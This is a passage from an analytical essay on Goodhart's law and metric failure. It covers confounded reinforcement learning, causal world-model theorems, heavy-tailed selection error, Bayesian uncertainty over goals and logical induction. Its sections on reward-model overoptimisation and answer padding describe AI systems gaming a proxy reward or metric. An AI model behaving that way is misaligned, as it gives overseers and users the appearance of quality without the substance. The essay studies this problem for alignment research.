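| Experiment | DQN, pressure visible | DQN, pressure hidden | A2C, pressure visible | A2C, pressure hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure changes at random | 5.39 | 2.05 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| Pressure tends to persist | 4.60 | 0.87 | 4.58 | 3.58 |

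With the pressure hidden, A2C found the best strategy in all ten runs of both experiments. DQN learned to press the button every time. In the first experiment, all ten DQN dogs pressed it whenever the reading was low and then went out without a coat. This strategy should earn 0.5 × 5.12 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.06 on average, close to the 2.05 Ashton measured. DQN did better than A2C in the first experiment when it could see the pressure, so it isn't simply the weaker algorithm.

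Ashton hypothesises that DQN's memory is partly to blame. It doesn't record what the dog did just before each reading, so it mixes up the good walks that follow genuine high readings with the disappointing ones that follow a press. This would favour the button because waiting and pressing both reduce the reward by 1, but only pressing guarantees a high reading. A learner that assigns the same value to all high readings, and a lower value to low ones, will therefore choose to press. With A2C, he suggests, the current policy itself implies whether the dog has been pressing the button.

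This is an early result from a toy problem with default settings. Ashton notes that A2C's success could be an artefact of this environment, and that a record of past actions might solve the problem. If such a record does solve it, the failure fits the reduction well, because the DQN dog lacks a fact, namely whether the pressure or its own paw made the reading high.

Later work gives reasons not to rely on the contrast between the two types of algorithm. Misleading correlations can affect on-policy learners too, according to the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023). If the items that users click on during training always come with clickbait, an agent may learn to rely on the clickbait. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) instead contrasts an agent that acts for itself with one that learns from records of another agent's actions. The records may omit something the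 other agent reacted to. For example, recordings used to train a driving program may include the positions and speeds of other cars but not the tail light that made the driver brake.

In the closest later test of this kind of learning, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) trained agents on recordings of an expert playing the video game Pong, but hid the opponent's position and the score from the agents. The expert tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so to a learner that can't see the opponent, shots to the centre look better than they are. Two versions of DQN failed to learn an effective policy from these recordings. A third version, which played the masked game itself, also failed, which suggests that the missing information accounts for part of the failure even without confounding.

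Li and colleagues then changed the algorithm to assume that any action the expert did not take earns the lowest possible reward and leads to the worst possible next state. Their version beat standard DQN in all twelve Atari games in which they had hidden from the learner something the demonstrator could see. It does better because it allows for a hidden variable, although it never learns what that variable is.

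### What a robust agent must have learned

The agents in these experiments fail because they lack causal knowledge, but the experiments don't show whether an agent could succeed without it. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent needs causal knowledge to do well however its environment changes.

The agent sees some of the variables in its environment and makes one decision. Its regret is the difference between the expected utility of the best policy and that of its own. Somebody then changes the environment by local interventions, which alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing it at some value or shifting it by a constant. They may also choose at random among several such changes. The agent is told the change, or the probabilities if the choice is random, but has no chance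 to practise in the changed environment.

If an agent's regret stays below some small δ after every possible change of this sort, then by the theorem its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model is exact if the regret is zero. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit some weak causal links.

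The idea is to observe where the agent changes its decision. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives a small example with two variables. Its numbers can be illustrated with a doctor who predicts whether a patient will recover. The doctor gets a utility of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Without a certain drug, 30% of patients recover, and with it, 90% do.

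The doctor now learns that someone will withhold the drug with probability q and will otherwise cure the patient outright. The prediction "no recovery" is right with probability 0.7q, and "recovery" with probability 1 − 0.7q. These are equal when q = 5/7, so an ideal doctor switches predictions there. An observer who knows nothing about the drug can present the doctor with many values of q, find the switch at 5/7, and calculate the chance of no recovery without the drug as 1/(2q) = 0.7.

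The observer then repeats the exercise with patients who all get the drug, but something prevents each patient's recovery with probability 1 − q. This time the doctor switches at q = 5/9, which implies a 90% chance of recovery with the drug when nothing prevents it. The drug changes the chance of recovery, so the diagram needs an arrow from drug to recovery.

A doctor who wrongly thinks the chance of no recovery without the drug is 0.6 switches from predicting recovery to predicting no recovery at q = 5/6 instead of 5/7. Just below 5/6, this doctor still predicts recovery, which is right about 42% of the time, while predicting no recovery would be right about 58% of the time. A guarantee that the doctor's regret never exceeds 0.01 therefore rules out an error this large.

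The same procedure works backwards through the diagram. The intuition, according to *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, is that an agent can control its utility despite disturbances only if it knows how the immediate causes of utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on. This holds even for variables the agent never observes.

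### How strong the assumptions are

The theorem requires the agent to cope with every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and few real agents come close. It also assumes the utility function is known, and it applies only if the best policy depends on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well by always taking the same action. The theorem also has exceptions in finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much utility varies but not its average.

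The most important restriction for metric failure is that the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. A doctor who only makes predictions satisfies this condition, but a teacher whose lessons change what pupils learn does not. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop the restriction, and a year later Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version without it in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. The algorithm in their workshop paper must still be given a good deal of information, including the probabilities that govern the variables directly affected by the decision. In many metric failures, the person was wrong about those probabilities, as the teacher who drilled was wrong about the immediate effects of drilling.

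Other work varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent with low regret on many multi-step goals in one fixed environment must have learned approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi proves a similar result for agents that only need to do well on average and may act partly at random.

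Nayebi's method offers the agent a series of bets. In each one, the agent must commit in advance to one of two outcomes, for instance that an action will succeed at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. As with the doctor, the value of k at which the agent switches from one choice to the other indicates the probability of success, and this estimate becomes more accurate as n grows. An agent can do well at n = 1 without an accurate model, but it needs one to succeed at long tasks.

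*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also covers agents that act at random or see only part of the world. Random choices make the reconstructed model less accurate, because an agent can mix several strategies without ever finding out exactly which is best. In the earlier theorems, the agent receives a description of its task or of what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes this description, so anything the agent knows about its situation must be in its memory of what has happened so far.

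### Necessary for what?

These theorems imply that an agent without an approximate causal model will do noticeably worse than it could have after at least one change to its environment or on at least one goal. This supports the view that causal ignorance is a serious source of failure. But ignorance isn't always harmful. A teacher who tutors out of habit gets the right result without knowing what drilling does, as long as nothing at her school changes.

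The reduction also needs the converse, that an agent that knows the causes avoids the failure. The formula for EU(i) already implies this for an agent with an exact model. Richens and Everitt show in a separate theorem that a slightly wrong model increases regret only slightly, for any utility function over the model's variables. An agent may still be unable to acquire such a model, either because the available data don't determine it or because finding it takes more computation than the agent has.

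The theorem applies to "any utility function", including wrong ones, which also limits what it guarantees. The teacher who aimed for exam scores instead of learning would have to understand everything that affects the score, including drilling, to keep her regret low whenever the syllabus or examiner changed. Her pupils would be better off if she understood less, because an agent can also use correct causal knowledge to exploit a metric.

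Such an agent may not even need to know about the goal. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only what is upstream of utility, and Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must represent distinctions its goals never test. If an agent's utility is the length of an answer, the upstream variables are how informative the answer is and the writer's style. Quality doesn't affect length, so the agent could respond perfectly to every change without representing quality. In the chain I → G → M, the goal is upstream of the metric, so an agent that aims robustly at the exam score would have to learn how learning works, though only as a means of raising the score.

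## Can an agent correct for the error in its metric by being uncertain about it?

An agent can have the right causal diagram and still choose badly, because it doesn't know how far each score is from the true value. Suppose an employer tests job applicants and hires whoever scores highest. G is an applicant's ability and M is the test score, with M = G + error. The error is the effect of everything other than ability, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. It is unrelated to ability and averages zero over all applicants.

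The top scorer's error doesn't average zero. To see why, compare the top scorer with the ablest applicant, who may be a different person. The top score is at least as high as the ablest applicant's score:

G(top) + error(top) ≥ G(ablest) + error(ablest)

Moving the terms around gives:

error(top) − error(ablest) ≥ G(ablest) − G(top) ≥ 0

Ability alone determines who the ablest applicant is, so that person's error averages zero. The top scorer's error is never smaller than the ablest applicant's, and it is larger whenever luck puts someone else first, so it is positive on average. The *AISC team report* reaches the same conclusion for any metric that is right on average for each option taken separately.

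This error grows with the number of applicants. If ability and error both follow normal distributions with variance 1, the highest score averages about 2.2 among 10 applicants and about 3.5 among 100, and half of each figure is error.

### Correcting the score

An employer who knows how ability and error are distributed can correct for this with Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior (a set of probabilities for the possibilities before the evidence comes in) and updates it on what one observes. For normal distributions with an average ability of 0, the corrected estimate is:

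E(G | M = m) = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error))

The fraction is the slope of the line that predicts G from M, calculated as it was for the length of answers. Its numerator is the covariance of M and G, which equals Var(G) because the error is unrelated to ability.

The corrected estimate, E(G | M), is unbiased even for the option the agent picks. It is the average of G over all cases with the same scores. The agent chooses using only those scores, so knowing its choice adds no information about G beyond what the scores already provide.

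If every option has the same error variance, the top scorer is still the best choice, in line with Garrabrant's advice. The correction changes the decision when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose G has mean 0 and variance 1, and an agent has to choose between two options:

| Option | Score M | True error variance | Expected G | Estimate if the agent assumes error variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
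| A | 4 | 3 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 3 × 1/1.5 = 2 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 |

An agent that knows the variances picks B and gets 2 on average. An agent that wrongly assumes an error variance of 1 for both options picks A, expecting 2 but getting 1 on average. The second agent has corrected for error and has the right causal diagram, but it has the wrong distribution for a random term.

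Sometimes nothing marks the unreliable scores. Suppose nine options in ten have an error variance of 0.25, the tenth has an error variance of 24, and the agent can't tell which is which. It then has to infer from each score how reliable that score is likely to be:

| Score M | Chance that the score is unreliable | Expected G |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 21% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.42 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.42 |
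| 5 | 99.7% | 0.21 |

A score of 5 is mostly evidence that the measurement went wrong. An agent that knew the overall error variance, about 2.6, but assumed the errors followed a single normal distribution would miss this. It would expect 1.4 from the option that scored 5 and 0.7 from the one that scored 2.5, so it would pick the worse option. To correct for the error, the agent needs to know the shape of the error's distribution as well as its variance.

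The AISC participants found a similar pattern when each option's error had its own standard deviation, drawn from an exponential distribution. Expected G was highest at moderate scores and fell back towards the average of all options at very high scores. When they gave the error distribution three peaks, at −1, 0 and 1, expected G rose and fell several times as the score increased, so a higher score can mean a lower expected G even when the score is not extreme.

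### Light and heavy tails

How far an agent can trust very high scores depends on the tails of the distributions, or how quickly extreme values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, they become rare very fast. In a normal distribution, for example, fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Under a power law, for example, doubling x divides that probability by about the same factor however large x already is.

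In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain why this matters by asking how a high total is most likely to arise. Suppose G and the error add up to an M of 8, and each has a probability proportional to e^(−x²/2), as in a normal distribution. An even split of 4 and 4 then has a probability proportional to e^(−16), while a split of 8 and 0 has only e^(−32). The even split is far more likely, so a high score contains plenty of G. If the probabilities are instead proportional to e^(−√x), the even split has e^(−4) and the lopsided one about e^(−2.8), so a single component probably supplied nearly the whole total.

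If G and the error have equally heavy tails, either could be that component, but if the error's tails are sufficiently heavier, that component is almost always the error. Thomas and Kwa prove that in that case, as the required score rises, the expected G of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options. They call this catastrophic because the agent does no better than by picking at random. If the error's tails are lighter than exponential and G has no upper limit, expected G instead rises without limit. Both results assume that G and the error are independent, in which case selecting on M is never worse than picking at random.

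In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use the same model to study whether M and G remain correlated among the options with the highest M. With normal distributions, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a fifth of the goal's, M remains useful until selection is stricter than about the top 1 in 270,000.

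Suppose instead that G is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential with an average of 0.1. Once the threshold passes a certain score, the average G of the selected options stays at about 0.9. With power-law error, this average first rises with the threshold, then drops sharply back towards 0.5, the average without selection.

M and G can even become negatively correlated among the top scorers. An option with a lower G needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, the average overshoot grows with the size of the error needed. Suppose the threshold is 4 and the density of the error falls as 1/x^3.5. Among options that reach the threshold, those with G = 0 exceed it by 2.7 on average and those with G = 1 by only 2, so the worse options have higher scores on average.

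El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for how strictly one can safely select. If the overall correlation between M and G is 0.99, one should not select more narrowly than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is very rough. In one of their own examples, where both G and the error follow power laws, it would put the limit at 1 in 256, but the correlation turns negative only at around 1 in 4 million.

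### Benign, weak and strong cases

The correlation can vanish while the goal still improves, so it is a poor guide to how much harm selection does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore classify cases mainly by what happens to the expected value of G as the threshold on M rises:

| Case | What happens as the threshold rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
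| None | M stays correlated with G, and expected G rises to its maximum | Power-law goal, error with thinner tails |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but expected G still rises to its maximum | Normal goal, normal error with a smaller variance |
| Weak | Expected G stays below some level short of its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, exponential or power-law error |
| Strong | Expected G falls to its minimum | Exponential goal, with the largest errors where the goal is lowest |

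The 2024 paper defined "weak" and "strong" differently. "Weak" meant a correlation near zero among the top scorers, and "strong" meant a negative correlation, so its example with a bounded goal and power-law error was strong. The example is weak by the later definitions because expected G falls back to its average, not its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that G and the error are independent. If both are normal, the expected G of high scorers is close to m × (Var(G) + C) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2C), where C is the covariance of G and the error. As long as G varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and the case is benign. Suppose instead that Var(G) = 1, Var(error) = 4 and C = −1.5, so that the error tends to be high where G is low. The fraction is then −0.5/2 = −0.25, and higher scores predict lower values of G. So even with light tails, selecting for high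 scores can lower G if the error is large and tends to be higher for bad options.

Their strong case is an exponential goal with power-law errors that tend to be largest when G is close to zero, its lowest possible value. Surprisingly, expected G falls faster as the threshold rises when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the threshold cuts expected G to a quarter if the error's density falls as 1/x³, and to a sixteenth if it falls as 1/x⁵. This is because a very large error in their model requires G to be very close to zero, and a lighter tail requires it to be even closer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse example, in which expected G falls without limit even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G.

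Thomas and Kwa acknowledge that the assumption of independence doesn't hold in real life. When people rate plans, the more complicated ones probably have larger effects and are harder to judge, so the errors would be larger for plans with larger effects. Sometimes the dependence helps, as with formal proofs, which anyone can check efficiently. A commenter suggests averaging many independent ratings, but points out that people who rate the same thing tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging would also only make very large power-law errors rarer, and the tail would still be heavy.

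These results bear on language models trained to score highly on a learned reward. Developers often add a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error in the reward has heavy tails, a model can still get an arbitrarily high reward at a low penalty while being of little real use.

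An agent that knows the distributions can avoid these failures. It would calculate E(G | M) for each option, find that the expected value of G peaks at a moderate score, and choose an option near that peak. The theorems apply to agents that choose the option with the highest M and, by extension, to agents that correct for the wrong kind of error.

Such a mistake can come from a single wrong number. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The metric underestimated this drift but was otherwise accurate, and its correlation with the goal was 0.8. The best of 100,000 candidate algorithms scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one with the highest metric scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but in this case the designer would clearly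 have needed to know how strongly the user's tastes drift.

### Armstrong's case for uncertainty

So far the agent has been unsure how well M measures a known goal. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, extends the idea to an agent that is unsure what the goal is. The agent assigns a probability to each utility function that might be right and maximises their probability-weighted average. He claims that if the agent properly accounts for all its uncertainty, no Goodhart problem remains.

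In one of his examples, which at first looks like a counterexample, a robot moves along a row of three squares. It earns a point for every turn it spends on the left square under one hypothesis, and for every turn on the right square under the other. It assigns these hypotheses probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and can't learn any more. Staying on the left earns it 0.501 points per turn in expectation. Walking back and forth would earn one point every four turns under either hypothesis, or 0.25 per turn. So the robot should go left and stay there forever, even though it assigns a 49.9% probability to earning nothing there.

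It isn't a metric failure for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to make one possible goal irrelevant, although it seems wrong. The robot is doing the equivalent of always playing the slot machine most likely to pay out. Suppose one person wants the robot on the left and another wants it on the right, and they must agree on a policy before they know which goal the robot will consider more probable. Both would prefer that it pick the more probable side and stay there rather than walk back and forth.

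Armstrong argues that similar behaviour would be alarming in a powerful AI system because people know things about their goals that the example leaves out, such as that returns diminish. If each further turn on the same square is worth slightly less, and the robot discounts the future, it keeps returning to both sides however unequal its probabilities are.

For uncertainty to make an agent hedge, its possible goals must also reward a compromise between them. Suppose the robot could instead stand on a square worth 0.7 on the left hypothesis and 0.5 on the right one. The expected value is 0.60, so it should compromise. But if the best square is worth 1.5 on one hypothesis and −0.1 on the other, the expected value is 0.70, and the robot should stand there even though it may be doing harm.

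*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), by Armstrong, gives an example in which an agent's uncertainty corrects for the error in its metric. There are 1,005 variables that people might care about. The agent knows that 5 of them matter, and that 100 of the other 1,000 do too, but not which 100. If neglecting any variable that matters ruins the outcome, the agent can't put all its resources into the 5 it knows about. Suppose 40 of the uncertain variables take a lot of resources to improve. The chance that at least one of them matters is over 98%, so the agent improves all 40 anyway.

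Even very general knowledge about the goal can help. Let W be the difference between the goal and the metric, so that G = M + W. If the agent considers every possible W exactly as likely as its opposite, −W, the two cancel out and the agent maximises M as if it were the goal. But as Armstrong observes in *All I know is Goodhart*, people who worry about a metric don't think W and −W are equally likely. In a factory where G is the number of nails and M is the number of straight pieces of metal, people plausibly want nails and don't care about other bits of metal. The opposite W would make the goal twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, and nobody has that goal.

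Suppose the agent learns only that maximising M would leave G lower than doing nothing would. If doing nothing gives an M of 0 and maximising gives 100, then W must be more than 100 points lower under the maximising plan, so the agent rejects that plan. A commenter objects that the agent may then find another plan with a very high M that is just as bad but that the new information doesn't rule out. Armstrong accepts that a single bit of information doesn't help much.

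Some people propose a more cautious rule than averaging, such as choosing the plan with the best worst-case result across several utility functions. Armstrong replies in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that they must have a reason to expect this rule to work, and the agent could include that reason in its probabilities. He also admits that the list of variables must be complete. If a variable that matters is missing, an agent that maximises the others might sacrifice it and reduce the true utility to zero.

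### Demski's objections

Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, but he changed his mind in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. He argues that if each utility function on the agent's list is somewhat wrong, their weighted average is probably somewhat wrong too. The average may withstand more optimisation pressure than any one of the functions, but he sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

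Armstrong's argument depends on realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses an agent considers is true. Suppose the true error variance is 3, as for option A, but the agent considers only 0.5 and 1. As it sees more scores, it becomes increasingly certain that the variance is 1, because 1 is closer to 3. It will keep expecting a G of 2 from options that score 4, when they actually give 1 on average. In other cases, the agent's beliefs never settle. Someone who repeatedly tosses a fair coin, and considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time, will keep swinging between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other.

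Demski would therefore also require calibration, which means that when an agent's estimate is 2, the results average 2. A calibrated learner that could see the results would notice that they averaged 1 when it estimated 2, and would halve those estimates without needing a hypothesis about why they were too high. But this works only for estimates the agent has had many chances to check, so it helps little with extreme options, which the agent has rarely or never tried.

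An agent may choose an outcome that is worthless by the true utility function even when that function is among its candidates. Scale each function to run from 0 to 1, and let w be the weight on the true one. An outcome that is perfect on the true function has an expected utility of at least w, while one that is worthless on it but perfect on all the others has 1 − w. The agent can therefore choose the worthless outcome if w is below 1/2. When w is above 1/2, the chosen outcome must have some true utility, but the guaranteed amount is small if w is only slightly above 1/2. A weight of 0.6 guarantees a true utility of only 1/3.

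This is the worst case, and Demski expects things would usually go better. The agent considers these functions plausible because they fit the same evidence about what people want, so an outcome that is terrible on one is unlikely to be perfect on all the rest. He worries that a powerful optimiser will look for exactly such outcomes. Familiar plans will do fairly well on every function, but there are many more unfamiliar plans, and the functions disagree more about them. The plan with the highest average may therefore be an unfamiliar one that does extremely well on most functions and terribly on one.

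### The replies

Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary. He hopes to ensure it by defining the goal as whatever results from a specified process of working out a person's preferences. The goal would then be on the list, provided that the list contains every possible result of that process. Demski is inclined to look for methods that don't need the true function on the list, partly because he doubts that people have a true function in any exact sense.

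Armstrong also replies that the threshold of 1/2 depends on utility being roughly proportional to resources. Suppose neglecting the true function lowers its value by 100 points and raises the value of the others by only 1. The agent will then protect the true function if it gives that function a weight above 1/101. Demski accepts that some further assumption is necessary but would rather not make one about resources.

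David Manheim argues in a comment that mixing metrics helps against causal mistakes in particular. An action that affects the true cause of the goal should improve most of the metrics people associate with it, whereas a trick usually improves only one. Demski replies with the example of an agent that thinks its goal is equally likely to be making paperclips or making staples. Some object might serve as both, but if it took more metal than a paperclip or a staple, the agent would do better to gamble on making only one.

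Which of them is right depends on the numbers. Suppose padding an answer raises its length by 3 and improves nothing else, while research raises its length and every other plausible measure of quality by 1. A writer who assigns probability w to length being what counts expects a gain of 3w from padding and 1 from research, so research wins if w is below 1/3. Uncertainty can therefore protect the writer, as Manheim says, but a writer who is 40% sure that length is what counts will still choose padding.

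Another commenter suggests that an uncertain agent would ask people before trying anything strange, because the answer would be very useful to it. Demski agrees that it would ask for a while. But asking has downsides, and the agent may eventually be left with hypotheses that no available evidence can distinguish. It would then optimise a mixture of them. He says an agent could instead maximise a weighted product of the utilities, so that reducing any one of them to zero would never be worthwhile, though he expects this to have other problems. He also sees promise in quantilization, where the agent picks at random from the better plans in a trusted set instead of taking the best one.

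### The estimate is another metric

The *AISC team report* separates the ideal probabilities, which would include everything the agent knows, from the ones the agent has estimated. The agent would do best to use the ideal ones, but it has only the estimates, because a good prior is hard to choose and an exact update often takes too much computation. The expected utility it calculates is therefore a metric for the expected utility it ought to maximise, and by picking the option with the highest calculated value, it again selects for error.

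This is what happened to the agent that assumed an error variance of 1. It replaced the scores 4 and 3 with the estimates 2 and 1.5, and the estimate for A was too high by 1. It could also represent its uncertainty about the variance, but it would then have to estimate how likely each variance was, and those probabilities could be wrong too. Representing uncertainty about those probabilities would raise the same problem again. Armstrong's proposal in *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata* includes some uncertainty about whether the agent has accounted for all its uncertainty, which adds another level but doesn't end the regress.

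The correction helps despite the regress. The raw score for A was too high by 3 and the estimate by only 1, so one level of Bayesian reasoning removed two thirds of the error. The AISC participants also hope that the first level reduces the problem, but they doubt that further levels would help. The first estimate should already use everything the agent knows, so if a second level improves on it, the agent didn't calculate the first one very well.

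New evidence about G can improve the estimate where another level can't. In one of Armstrong's examples, people tell a robot what fraction of the kinds of object around it are worth protecting. They first say one in twelve, then one in nine after it has crushed too many, then one in six, although the true figure is one in three. If the robot notices that people always revise the figure upward, it can go straight to one in three. It does this by comparing earlier estimates with what people said afterwards, which is close to what Demski means by calibration.

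### Is this ignorance, and could the agent remove it?

In each of these failures, the agent didn't know something that would have changed its choice, such as the variance of an error, the weight of a tail or a variable missing from a list, so the failures support the reduction. They fit less well with Mateusz's key principle that every failure comes from a causal mistake. The agent that chose option A knew which variables affected which, and its mistake counts as causal only because he includes the distributions of the random terms in the causal model. An agent that is unsure which utility function is right is ignorant of its own goal, assuming it has a definite one.

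Whether the agent could have removed its ignorance depends heavily on the case. The employer can see how able its hires turn out to be. After enough hires, it will know how far to trust the test, at least for ordinary scores.

Without such a check, more scores of the same kind don't help. Suppose ability and error are both normally distributed, and the scores have a variance of 4. If ability has a variance of 1 and the error 3, a score of 4 implies an expected ability of 1. If ability has a variance of 3 and the error 1, the same score implies an expected ability of 3. Both possibilities produce exactly the same distribution of scores.

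If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, the employer could tell how much of the variance in scores comes from ability, because the covariance of the two scores would equal the variance of ability. But if both tests favour fast readers, the employer will mistake part of the error for ability.

Rare, large errors are even harder to learn about. Suppose the metric hugely overrates 3 in every 1,000 options. An agent that checks 1,000 options at random has about a 5% chance of seeing none of these errors. If it then searches a million options for the highest score, about 3,000 of them will be hugely overrated, and one of those will probably score highest. To learn about errors this rare, the agent has to check far more options than it ordinarily would, and the more options it plans to search, the rarer the errors it has to know about.

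If nobody could have discovered the heavy tail, then choosing the top score may have been the best decision available, and strictly speaking the disappointment was bad luck rather than a metric failure. This preserves the reduction, but it also means that some of the worst outcomes don't count as metric failures. An agent that can see its results and still overestimates year after year can't attribute the error to bad luck. But an agent that acts on its beliefs about people's values may never see its results, since, as the AISC participants point out, it may have no reliable way to update those beliefs once it is in use. Its choices then depend heavily on the prior that its designers gave it.

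## Is limited computation a separate source of failure?

The employer who trusted the test too much lacked a fact about the test. An agent can make the same kind of mistake without missing any fact about the world. Suppose engineers have written a simulator for testing drone designs. Each scenario is defined by sixty yes-or-no settings, such as whether it is raining, so there are 2^60 scenarios, or about 1.15 × 10^18. All are equally likely, and a given design always gets the same result, pass or fail, in a given scenario. G is a design's pass rate over all scenarios. The agent has the simulator's complete code and wants the design with the highest G.

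This pass rate is an expected utility, as in EU(i), with a utility of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The agent knows every rule and probability in the formula, but it can't add up 2^60 terms, which would take about 36,500 years per design at a million scenarios a second. So the agent runs each design in 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios and uses the share that the design passes as the metric M.

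Suppose there are 1,000 designs, and each truly passes 90% of all scenarios. The standard error of M, its typical distance from the true rate, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

If each design gets its own random scenarios, the errors are independent and close to normal. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.24 standard errors, so the best-looking design has an apparent pass rate of about:

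0.9 + 3.24 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.931

This is selection on error again. It does no harm when all the designs are equally good, but it does if the agent can also choose an older design that engineers have proved passes exactly 92% of scenarios. An agent that relies on M rejects the older design for a new one, expecting a 93% pass rate and getting 90%. This is a metric failure if the agent could have known better beforehand.

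The agent could have corrected its estimate of the winning design with almost no extra computation. The scores of the 1,000 new designs have a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, which is what chance alone would produce if the designs were equally good. If the agent had noticed this, it would have estimated every new design's pass rate at about 90%. It could also have tested the winner in another 1,000 random scenarios, where the design would pass about 90% of the time. This would add only 0.1% to the million runs the agent had already done.

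So limited computation made the agent uncertain, but it didn't force the agent to choose badly. Whether it ever can depends on what "could have known" means. If it covers everything the agent's information implies, the agent fails whenever a design it never tried is better, just as a chess player fails whenever they miss the best move. If it covers only what the agent had time to work out, many of these cases aren't failures, just as bad luck isn't. The second reading seems fairer but is harder to apply, because deciding which calculations are worth doing also takes computation.

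### Do the two sources blur into one?

Ignorance and limited computation appear side by side in the reduction. Mateusz considers separating failures of knowledge from failures of computation but decides that the distinction is irrelevant to his typology. He assumes that all knowledge results from inference, so an agent that hasn't inferred something doesn't know it, whatever the reason.

The statistics support him. Suppose a second agent has no simulator and tests each design by flying real drones in 1,000 random conditions. If each design has a true pass rate of 90%, the standard error is again 0.0095 and the best-looking design again appears to pass about 93% of the time. Nobody could tell from the two sets of scores which agent lacked observations and which lacked computing time, and the same correction works for both.

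But the remedies are different. The second agent has to fly more drones, while the first can learn everything it wants without looking at the world again. It may not even need to run more scenarios. If it reads the code and sees that a design fails exactly when three particular settings are all "yes", it knows that the design passes 7/8 of scenarios, or 87.5%. The writer who had only the lengths and qualities of past answers could not have figured out whether padding works, however hard they thought, because two different causal diagrams fitted that data perfectly.

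Mateusz himself uses the distinction when he describes functional errors. An agent may be wrong about the function that connects its action to the goal, or it may have the right function but derive the wrong ranking of actions from it. He links the first mistake to incomplete knowledge and the second to insufficient computation.

Whether the sources blur matters little for the reduction, which allows for both. It matters more for his key principle that every failure comes from misunderstanding causes. The agent with the simulator had the right arrows, functions and distributions of the random terms. One could reply that it was wrong about the function from designs to pass rates, which is also a causal relationship. But then every calculation an agent hasn't finished counts as a causal misunderstanding, and the principle no longer gives anyone a reason to look for a missing arrow.

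### Doubt about what known facts imply

A deeper reason to separate missing information from limited computation is that ordinary probability theory can represent only the uncertainty that comes from missing information. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer running a known program. Someone who knows the program might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin landed. Or they might be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, which they could work out but haven't.

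Uncertainty of the second kind is called logical uncertainty. The laws of probability don't allow it, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the rules of arithmetic imply it, so anyone certain of those rules must be certain of the digit too. In the same way, the simulator's code implies each design's pass rate, so an ideal Bayesian agent that is certain of the code must know the exact rate rather than estimate it as "about 90%, give or take 1%".

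The agent in the example avoided this problem by applying probability to the random choice of scenarios and treating the simulator as a black box. That works for an average over a random sample, but it helps little with a single question, such as whether a design passes the one scenario that matches tomorrow's weather, when the agent has no time to run that scenario.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent can't fix this by starting with rough probabilities for mathematical claims and updating them as people prove theorems. No computable set of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so an agent that starts from a computable prior has no correct hypothesis on its list, which means realizability fails. The agent's beliefs can then swing back and forth as it learns more theorems, just as the beliefs of the person tossing a fair coin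 did.

Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities that gives up some consistency to be computable. It treats each mathematical claim as a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a claim is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Every day a theorem prover proves more statements, traders place orders, and the reasoner sets new prices.

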